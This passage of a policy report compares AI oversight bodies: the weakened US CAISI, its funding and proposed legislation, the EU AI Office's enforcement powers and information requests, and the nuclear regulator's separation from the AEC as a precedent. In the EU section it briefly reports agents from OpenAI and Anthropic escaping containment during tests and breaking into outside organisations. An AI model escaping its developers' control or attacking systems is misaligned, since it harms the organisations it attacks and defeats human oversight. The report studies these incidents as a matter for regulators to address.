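CAISI also had little influence over the biggest AI decisions made during Fall's time there. Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted Anthropic technology only days before that technology went offline. Fall received a technical briefing and later met Anthropic and administration officials. But Transformer describes the export decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and his former AI adviser, David Sacks. No law required them to consider CAISI's advice.

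Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISI has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is acting director while still running NIST. By August members of Congress were asking why the assessments had stopped appearing. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Its motives may have been mixed, since a well-funded voluntary tester constrains a developer less than a regulator would.

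The halt made CAISI's work almost invisible. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable describe several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately, but outsiders can't tell. Without published reports, other examiners also can't study its methods, repeat its tests and point out mistakes, which is how an evaluation body's doctrine improves.

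Recruitment may suffer too. The Federation of American Scientists points out in its laboratory proposal that top researchers have been leaving industry for much lower-paid university jobs because they want more freedom in their research. CAISI cannot compete with companies on pay, so the chance to publish was one of the best things it could offer.

On 29 September Trump signed the order behind the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in communications and in documents not set by statute. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change matters little in itself, but no law had fixed the old name, just as no law protected the director or the reports.

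### An informal line to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI, so the terms of the arrangement are unclear.

Critics see a loss of independence. CAISI's findings concern cyberattacks and biological weapons, and officials close to the president could soften or withhold a result that would embarrass a favoured company. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to detect because it may leave no record of who asked for what.

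Others told the Associated Press that the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The spring's events support this view. White House officials were already deciding what happened to frontier models, and CAISI's test results reached them late or carried little weight. A direct line to those officials might at least get them the results before they decide.

The gain in influence is plausible, and the loss of independence may be smaller than it looks, because CAISI had little independence to lose. Its position three levels down in the government, formally under NIST and Commerce, had not kept the White House from removing a director or the administration from stopping the reports.

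The British institute, AISI, also moved closer to the centre of government when it joined the Cabinet Office, but the move was public, MPs know which minister to question, and AISI has continued to publish. If the report is right, CAISI has gained access to power without any of this. Resuming publication of its assessments would be the simplest way for CAISI to show that its new reporting line has not compromised them.

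### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal AI policy. It does not test models. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies among those the Force will consult.

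Clayton has three vice-chairs, who run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the federal personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Neither Clayton nor any of his vice-chairs works for Commerce, where the government's testers are. But the personnel office, run by Scott Kupor, can approve pay above the normal federal limit for critical jobs, so the Force could ease CAISI's hiring problem without waiting for Congress.

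The Force's main task is to deliver a report to the president and his chief of staff within 120 days. According to press accounts of its charter, the report will cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The Force will also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027.

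It is probably too early to judge the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a one-page promise of internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. By early December the companies had promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year and wanted an independent committee, which will check compliance, to meet by 31 January, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report.

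Trump linked the Force to the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'* noted in October that nothing the White House had released gave the Force a role in enforcement. Clayton has suggested that AI rules could develop as they did in finance, where regulators and banks worked out risk models together. But financial regulators can also inspect and punish the firms they talk to, and CAISI can do neither. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat working on an AI bill, complained that the Force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

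The Force could become an important user of CAISI's work. A report on standards for advanced models needs evidence about what those models can do, and CAISI is the obvious federal office to supply it. But the Force could also take over decisions on AI while CAISI remains a small office that nobody has to consult.

### How much smaller than AISI?

Published comparisons put CAISI's budget at a tenth, an eighth or roughly a sixth of AISI's. They mostly differ in what they count.

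| Comparison | CAISI's money | AISI's money |
|---|---|---|
| About one-tenth (Federation of American Scientists) | $10 million a year, mid-2025 | The memo lists £100 million (about $125 million) of initial funding |
| About one-eighth (ABC News, November 2026) | $10 million a year | Implies about $80 million a year |
| Just over one-sixth (Transformer, summer 2026) | About $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year | Implies a little under $90 million a year |

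The memo's own figures give a ratio of about one-twelfth. They also set a year of American spending against the British taskforce's initial funding in 2023, so this comparison is the least useful of the three.

The other two ratios are consistent with each other. Mint put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or $83 million to $89 million at $1.25 to $1.35 to the pound. That is slightly more than eight times the $10 million CAISI received from Congress. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because CAISI received the loan over two years. This raises CAISI's total to $15 million and lowers the ratio to between five and six.

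The loan covered the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, the second of which ended in September 2026. One-eighth is therefore the better ratio for late 2026, unless CAISI has found other money. None of the three ratios appears to include the extra £120 million that the British government promised in October, so the gap will widen if AISI spends it.

### What a larger office would cost

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes an expanded version called CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, after $155 million to $275 million to set up. The running costs come to roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year per technical employee, far more than a federal salary, because they would also cover support staff, computing and security.

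The memo proposes that CAISI+ run tests and do safety research, and that its director warn the president directly about serious AI threats. CAISI+ would also have its own computing centre, sealed off from the internet and built to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The centre could be modest, since the memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to test frontier models. Securing it would be harder, and without that security, according to the memo, CAISI+ could not hold copies of developers' models at all. Work was meant to begin in 2025 and reach full capacity by early 2027, which is no longer realistic.

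The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated the staff needed for each task in the AI Action Plan and Lutnick's announcement. It assumed everyone would be paid at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale and multiplied salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, which gives about $350,000 a person. It added 10 percent for other overheads, then 10 percent of the new total for contractors and 8 percent of it for computing.

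On these assumptions, a limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests and set baseline standards but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. A fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million. The institute calls this figure a minimum in one place and a maximum in another, so it is best read as a rough central estimate.

The two plans imply teams of similar size. The Institute for Progress assigns $52 million to CAISI's four main areas of work, enough for about 150 people at $350,000 each. But its method leaves less than $6 million a year for computing and includes no separate budget for building a secure centre, which probably explains much of the difference in cost. The federation's figures are a better guide for a government that wants to examine models from the inside, while the institute's are more useful for an office that tests models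 on the developers' own systems.

Some of the institute's assumptions look optimistic. It expects most tests to last many years once CAISI has built them, so that engineers can move to other work. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably, so evaluators may have to keep building harder tests as long as models improve. The institute also admits that its flat salary understates the cost of senior researchers.

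Current plans are closer to the limited version. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal year 2027, before Mythos showed how good AI had become at cyberattacks. A bill in the House would authorise only $20 million a year.

Even $84 million will not attract many senior researchers if each earns less than half what a company pays. The America First Policy Institute suggests letting agencies hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon can already do with some specialists. It also proposes a reserve of industry experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year, though none of them should test models from a company they will return to.

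### Where Congress might put it

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed at least five homes for federal AI evaluation.

| Host | Plan | What the host would add | What it could distort | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | AI Security and Innovation Act | Standards expertise and industry's trust | Low pay and little influence would continue | House committee approved it unanimously, June 2026 |
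| Another part of Commerce | Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act | More money and a higher rank | Pressure to promote American AI | Sponsors turned to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was reworking in late 2026 |
| National Security Agency | American AI Security Act | Security clearances and knowledge of cyberattacks | Secrecy, and a focus on weapons and hacking | Introduced 10 November 2026, now with two House committees |
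| Energy Department, apparently | Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 | Supercomputers and nuclear expertise | Priority for the department's own security work | Sponsors pressed for a vote, September 2026 |
| Contractor-run laboratory | National AI Laboratory | Higher pay and freedom to publish | Dependence on Commerce for work and money | Proposal only |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would leave CAISI where it is and establish it in law for the first time. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, called its $20 million a year insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee's chairman supported more money but worried about delaying the bill, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI can hire, which could matter as much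 as the budget because the office is short of experts. Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew that amendment too.

The bill orders a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another Commerce office or to a standalone agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. It makes sense to put CAISI into law before deciding where to place it, because the team is small, has already lost two directors, and could lose more people in a move.

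Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act goes further. It would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, authorise $100 million, and have CAISI license private auditors. That sum would cover the Institute for Progress's full version. But licensing auditors would bring CAISI close to being a regulator, which could make developers less open with it.

The draft stalled, largely because most Democrats thought it would override too many state AI laws. The two sponsors then promoted the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without Obernolte. It describes changes to the act's rules on state laws, incident reporting and audits, but does not say where the new version would place CAISI.

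The American AI Security Act, proposed by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would move the testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. Commerce would write the rules, so the NSA would not set the standards for its own tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. In most cases, a developer could release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

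The NSA has staff with security clearances and deep knowledge of cyberattacks, but it keeps most of its work secret. A developer might also worry that a spy agency would use the vulnerabilities it finds instead of helping to fix them. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so a model that escapes its developer's control without helping anyone build a weapon might receive little attention.

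The bill lets a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it makes the size of the review team crucial. Leading developers release models about two months apart and reviews can last up to 60 days, so the NSA could have several models to test at almost any time.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. Their bill appears to give the job to the Energy Department, although *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) does not name the department. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could test models on secure machines sooner than Commerce could build its own. Its culture would suit questions about nuclear weapons better than those about whether a chatbot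 deceives its users. The department might also hesitate to criticise companies whose cooperation it needs for its scientific work.

The National AI Laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, run by a contractor for the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the contractor could compete with industry for staff while letting researchers publish. A small prototype would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full laboratory, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

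A laboratory on this model usually takes about 18 months to set up. Commerce would have to show that no existing centre can do the work, and CAISI would still need enough experts to judge the contractor's results. The federation also reports past complaints about similar centres, including that the Energy Department micromanaged them and that laboratories drifted beyond their original missions. The laboratory would work best as an addition to CAISI, because replacing CAISI would leave the government paying for advice that few of its own staff could check.

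Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, after an election in which many voters said AI and data centres influenced their choice. Trump still opposes federal AI regulation and could veto a bill, so one that strengthens CAISI has better prospects than one that lets the NSA hold back an AI release.

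Support for putting CAISI into law crosses party lines. The America First Policy Institute wants a statute to stop a future Democratic administration from changing CAISI's mission, while others want one because of what the Trump administration has already done. How much protection either group gets will depend on the law's details. A law that only gave CAISI a name and a budget would not have stopped the White House from dismissing Burns or the administration from halting the reports.

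Moving CAISI to another department would not have prevented those decisions either, since the president directs every department. The law would help more if it required CAISI to publish its assessments, except for dangerous details, and to tell Congress whenever officials delay one. It should also exempt a reasonable number of experts from the pay limits. None of this would require CAISI to leave NIST, where developers already know its staff.

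## The EU AI Office: an enforcer inside the European Commission

The British and American institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can demand answers from developers, order changes to a model and impose fines. The Commission has had those powers only since 2 August 2026, two and a half years after it created the Office.

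### An office older than its law

*Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) traces the idea of a European AI agency to a 2017 parliamentary resolution and a 2019 report. The Commission did not include such an agency when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament then pressed for a central AI office but got a smaller one inside the Commission, according to hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv.

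The Commission founded the office on 24 January 2024, nine days before the member states approved the Act (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*). It acted by its own decision, without waiting for Parliament, because it wanted to start preparing as soon as possible. *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (European Commission, 2024) placed the office in DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy.

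Model developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the office gained the power to enforce them a year later. In the meantime it could organise a code of practice, meet developers and set up a panel of scientists before it had to act against anyone. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in their dealings with the office, found its approach in those years very cooperative (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). This period was in effect an incubation, although nobody had planned a separation.

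DG CONNECT sets the office's priorities through its annual management plan. The founding decision also gave the office a second job, supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI" and the EU's economic growth. This creates the same conflict of interest that the US Department of Commerce has.

In July 2026 a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus extended the office's oversight to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems the office can inspect premises and interview people, according to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

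### From a question to a fine

The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest of the AI Act. Under Article 53, every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

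The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). This avoids a scoring dispute like METR's over GPT-5.6 Sol, because computation is easier to measure than skill. But *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) warns that the threshold is quickly becoming outdated as smaller models become more capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer can contest that decision, and Novelli and colleagues expect rich companies to use this right to delay the stricter rules.

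If the office suspects a breach, it can proceed in four steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission requests documents or other information. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a misleading answer.
2. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92, or have independent experts do it.
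3. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million, including the leading American developers. A developer also risks a fine for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation, so the office, unlike AISI, does not depend on goodwill for access. Losing the European market would probably hurt a large developer more than any fine.

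The office cannot take any of these binding decisions itself. As Novelli and colleagues explain, it advises the Commission, which decides. If its staff found a dangerous model, the Commission would still have to agree before anything happened to the developer.

### The first requests

The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Some questions concerned training data and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of models after release.

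The letters had the misleading title "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request under the rules for AI systems, but the European Commission's official text, *Article 91*, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply the information.

The office then turned to the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. It decided that the documents the two companies had published voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe.

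Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained why in Lisbon three days later. The companies had reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A legal duty to report is of limited use if the developer has not noticed the incident. The office also has a whistleblower channel, which may help when somebody inside the company is aware of a problem.

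OpenAI and Anthropic both replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have a strong case. The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. The Commission would probably answer that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, so a badly contained test could itself be a breach. If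 the companies win this argument, the EU will be able to punish a careless release but not a careless test, even though the damage in 2026 came from tests.

### Borrowed expertise

The office drew its first staff from its host department, DG CONNECT. The founding decision called for officials who already worked on AI there or could be moved from other work. Contract staff were to be paid from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for spreading digital technology. The decision set no target for the number of staff. It also offered experts no special pay, although the British taskforce did.

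The Act did not fill this gap. Novelli and colleagues point out that it requires national AI authorities to have enough permanent staff with expertise in fields such as AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Governments must report on this to the Commission every two years. The Act sets no similar requirement for the AI Office, perhaps because lawmakers assumed that DG CONNECT would provide the people. Novelli and colleagues expected recruitment to be very difficult because the office competes for experts with some of the best-funded companies in the world.

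The office also draws on other parts of the Commission. Under its founding decision, the office is to work with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency on testing models, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has helped work out what counts as a general-purpose model. In 2026 the office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

In the spring of 2026, before its powers began, the Commission, much like AISI, depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had met officials four or five times without discussing access, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. The Commission can now demand an evaluation, which AISI cannot do. But AISI already has laboratories, while in September the Commission was still building the secure environments in which to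 test the most advanced models, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

Outside contractors could fill the gap, since the Act lets the office appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Novelli and colleagues complain that the Act does not say how to choose them. They suggest copying Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which sets precise criteria for medical evidence and commissions independent reviews.

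The office has also started to write criteria for the outside evaluators whom developers must use to test models with systemic risk. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring these evaluators' skill and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free of the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol would be hard to judge by this standard, because OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

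### Sixty scientists with a right to raise the alarm

The Act also gives the office a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to classify a model as systemically risky, which brings it under the stricter duties. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work.

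The panel's right to issue alerts partly makes up for the office's lack of independence. Officials in DG CONNECT answer to their managers, but the panel's members serve in a personal capacity and must be independent of AI developers. If the Commission ignored an alert, someone might ask why, but an alert does not require anyone to restrict a model.

The member states had to approve the panel's rules in March 2025, and they insisted on quotas by nationality. At least one expert must come from each member state, and 80 percent must come from the EU or four closely associated countries. That leaves 12 seats for everyone else, including people from the United States and Britain, where much of the experience with frontier models is. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country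 had a suitable expert. The rules do let the Commission leave a national seat unfilled if no candidate is good enough. Zenner also wanted people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies that build them, and said earlier EU expert groups had relied too much on generalists.

The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, only two months before enforcement began. Members contributed questions to the requests about the escaped agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that late-November meeting, they were still deciding what to work on first in areas such as cyber risk and loss of control. Part-time advisers can improve an investigation by contributing questions, but they cannot replace full-time testers.

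To avoid duplication, Novelli and colleagues would merge the panel with the Advisory Forum, which represents companies, universities and civil society groups. This seems unwise. They themselves describe the forum as an institutional form of lobbying, and the panel's warnings carry weight because no company has a seat on it.

### A rulebook written with the companies it binds

The Act states developers' duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before those duties began. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and other groups. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report.

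The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Some of the code's requirements are easy to check. An examiner can find out in an afternoon whether a company uses multi-factor authentication to protect its models, a measure described in ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*. But the code also requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity", which two examiners could interpret differently. The code is guidance for developers, so the office still needs to give its own examiners guidance on how to judge such requirements.

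The code was useful even before the Commission could enforce the Act. In April 2026, a Commission spokesman cited Anthropic's commitment to the code as a reason the company had to assess and reduce the risks of its cybersecurity models, which it had not released in Europe (RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*).

Drafting rules with the companies they bind creates a risk of capture. Independent experts drafted the text, but developers had influence over it because they know the technology best and the office needed them to sign. The founding decision required the office to set up forums where developers could contribute to codes of practice. Some companies want a larger role. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety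 standards alongside government oversight, because practices change so fast.

The law limits the damage a weak code could do. Companies do not have to sign, and signing does not release them from the Act, so the Commission can still act against a signatory that breaks the Act. But officials may hesitate to punish a company that has followed the code exactly. The office helped to organise the code and now judges whether companies comply, and Kalkar and colleagues would prefer to separate those jobs.

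### The case for a separate agency

Novelli and colleagues compare three designs for AI oversight in the EU. The EU could keep oversight inside the Commission, give it to an arm's-length agency, or divide it between the two. They consider the divided design the most robust. At present, oversight sits mainly inside the Commission.

A separate agency would have its own legal identity, a clearer mission and more freedom from the Commission's politics. It could also be more open than the AI Office, which follows the Commission's rules on access to documents. Those rules let officials withhold documents to protect a company's commercial interests, and they could easily use them to withhold the results of a model evaluation.

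Novelli and colleagues add that an agency could issue binding decisions, citing the European Medicines Agency and the European Food Safety Authority as models. These examples are weak support, because the medicines agency assesses new drugs but the Commission authorises them, and the food authority mainly gives scientific advice. An AI agency modelled on either would still need the Commission to act on its findings.

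An agency could also drift away from EU policy or become isolated. For example, it might limit its workload by refusing to look at products that combine AI with other technology. Research on existing EU agencies suggests that most stay close to their parent department, which makes drift less likely but also means that legal separation brings less independence than its supporters hope. Novelli and colleagues would guard against drift by having the Commission keep units that duplicate the agency's work. That would be difficult because AI experts are scarce and the EU already has trouble hiring enough of them for one team.

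Placing the office inside the Commission was faster than creating a new agency, which would have needed its own legislation. The Commission created the office within seven weeks of the political agreement on the Act. Novelli and colleagues accept the same argument for national authorities. For Germany, they prefer a centre of AI expertise inside an existing regulator, such as the banking regulator, partly because a new agency takes so long to establish.

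The Commission also has experience punishing large technology companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under another digital law. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, can invite the heads of the leading developers to talks, as she promised to do in September, and they are likely to come.

The Commission's political weight can also discourage enforcement. The Commission negotiates trade for the whole EU, and President Trump has accused it of using technology laws to target American companies. It could be tempted to delay a case against OpenAI to protect a trade deal. There is no evidence that it has done so, but the AI Office could not prevent such a delay, because the officials who investigate and the politicians who negotiate belong to the same institution.

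Testing would be the best part of the office to separate. A European evaluation agency could set its own pay, publish its results and stay separate from DG CONNECT's work promoting AI. The Commission would keep the power to demand information, restrict models and impose fines, since it already has the lawyers and legal authority to do so. Stix warned in 2021 that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so the EU should first finish its test environments and learn from a few evaluations what the agency would need.

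## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: a regulator split from a promoter

The EU AI Office and CAISI both belong to departments that also promote AI. American nuclear regulators had the same conflict of interest for twenty years, until Congress moved them into a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC opened in January 1975, so there is half a century of evidence about what separation changed.

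### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the country's nuclear weapons, had to encourage these companies and also keep their reactors safe.

The two jobs came into conflict in 1956, when a company applied to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, found too little information to be sure that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. Before the staff had finished their own review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking. The commissioners then approved the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. According to an official NRC history, the AEC refused to give the governor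 of Michigan a copy of the panel's report. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing any radiation.

When the congressional committee that supervised the AEC asked its staff whether to split the agency, they advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit to a purely regulatory agency. Congress instead wrote the safeguards committee into law in 1957, made its reports on licence applications public and required a hearing for every reactor. The staff were probably right about recruitment, since most people who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors. But Congress set no date for reconsidering a split, and the AEC continued to both promote and regulate nuclear power for another seventeen years.

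By the late 1960s, companies were building reactors so large that a melted core might break through the containment building, which was meant to hold in radioactivity after an accident. Safety now depended on emergency cooling systems, which nobody had tested at full scale. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho for years, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to a new type of reactor it wanted to develop.

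In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran experiments on an electrically heated model core, nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant's path, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. A real core was twelve feet long and differed in other ways, so the experiments did not show that real systems would fail. But they raised doubts about the methods the AEC used to predict such an accident.

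The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee, and it published interim safety rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem. It then had to hold 135 days of hearings, at which its own experts disagreed about the rules. The NRC's historians point out that the regulatory staff had taken the experiments seriously and often imposed strict requirements against the industry's wishes, but the AEC's secrecy made that hard for outsiders to believe.

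Companies were unhappy too. The licensing and inspection workload grew sixfold in the 1960s while the staff grew by only half, and the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, according to Longstreth and colleagues. James Schlesinger, who became chairman in 1971, tried to fix the AEC from the inside. He told industry leaders that the agency would act as a referee and no longer fight their political battles, but the disputes continued.

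By 1974, according to the NRC, supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted to split the AEC. Critics wanted a tougher regulator, while President Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted one that would license plants faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975. The NRC took over regulation. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons, research and the promotion of nuclear power, and became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) covers this history in detail.

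### What the new commission inherited

The NRC's first experts were the AEC's regulatory staff, who moved across with their rules and unfinished cases. An AI body that left its host in the same way would avoid the hardest part of starting up, which is finding experts. The main legal change gave the NRC final authority over safety, so nobody responsible for developing reactors could overrule it.

The staff also brought their habit of regulating "power plants not people", which meant that they checked the equipment and left the companies to decide how to run it. This approach mattered in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

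The national laboratories, where much of the country's reactor research took place, went to the agency that promoted nuclear power. The NRC could pay them for safety studies but did not control them, so it still relied on the promoter's laboratories after the legal separation. AI evaluators are in a similar position when they run their tests on cloud services owned by companies that sell AI.

### An argument about numbers

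The NRC also inherited the half-finished Reactor Safety Study, which was meant to estimate the chance of a severe accident. The AEC had recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct it in 1972. Traditionally, the AEC had assumed that a particular accident would happen and asked whether the plant's equipment could cope, without estimating how likely the accident was.

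Rasmussen's team used probabilistic risk assessment. The analyst lists the chains of failures that could lead to a melted core, multiplies the probabilities along each chain, and then adds up the chains. Here is a simple example with invented numbers:

| Chain of failures | Chance of the first failure, per year | Chance that the second follows | Chance of a melted core, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
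| A large pipe breaks, then the emergency cooling fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A valve sticks open, then the operators turn down the cooling by mistake | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The total chance of a melted core is 11 in a million per reactor per year. A country with a hundred such reactors would average about one every 900 years.

If the operators make that mistake one time in ten instead of one in a thousand, the probability of the second chain rises to 1 in 1,000, and the country should expect an accident every ten years. One poor guess about human behaviour would change the estimate by a factor of about ninety. But the stuck valve is the bigger danger in both cases, so the analyst can be badly wrong about the total and still know which problem to fix first.

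Multiplying probabilities also goes wrong when failures share a cause. Two backup pumps that each fail one time in a hundred will both fail one time in ten thousand only if their failures are independent. If their power cables run side by side, one fire could disable both. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around control cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for over seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

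The NRC released the final study that October. Although it had no duty to promote nuclear power, the agency still did so in its press release, stating that fatal accidents at nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than fatal accidents in other human activities.

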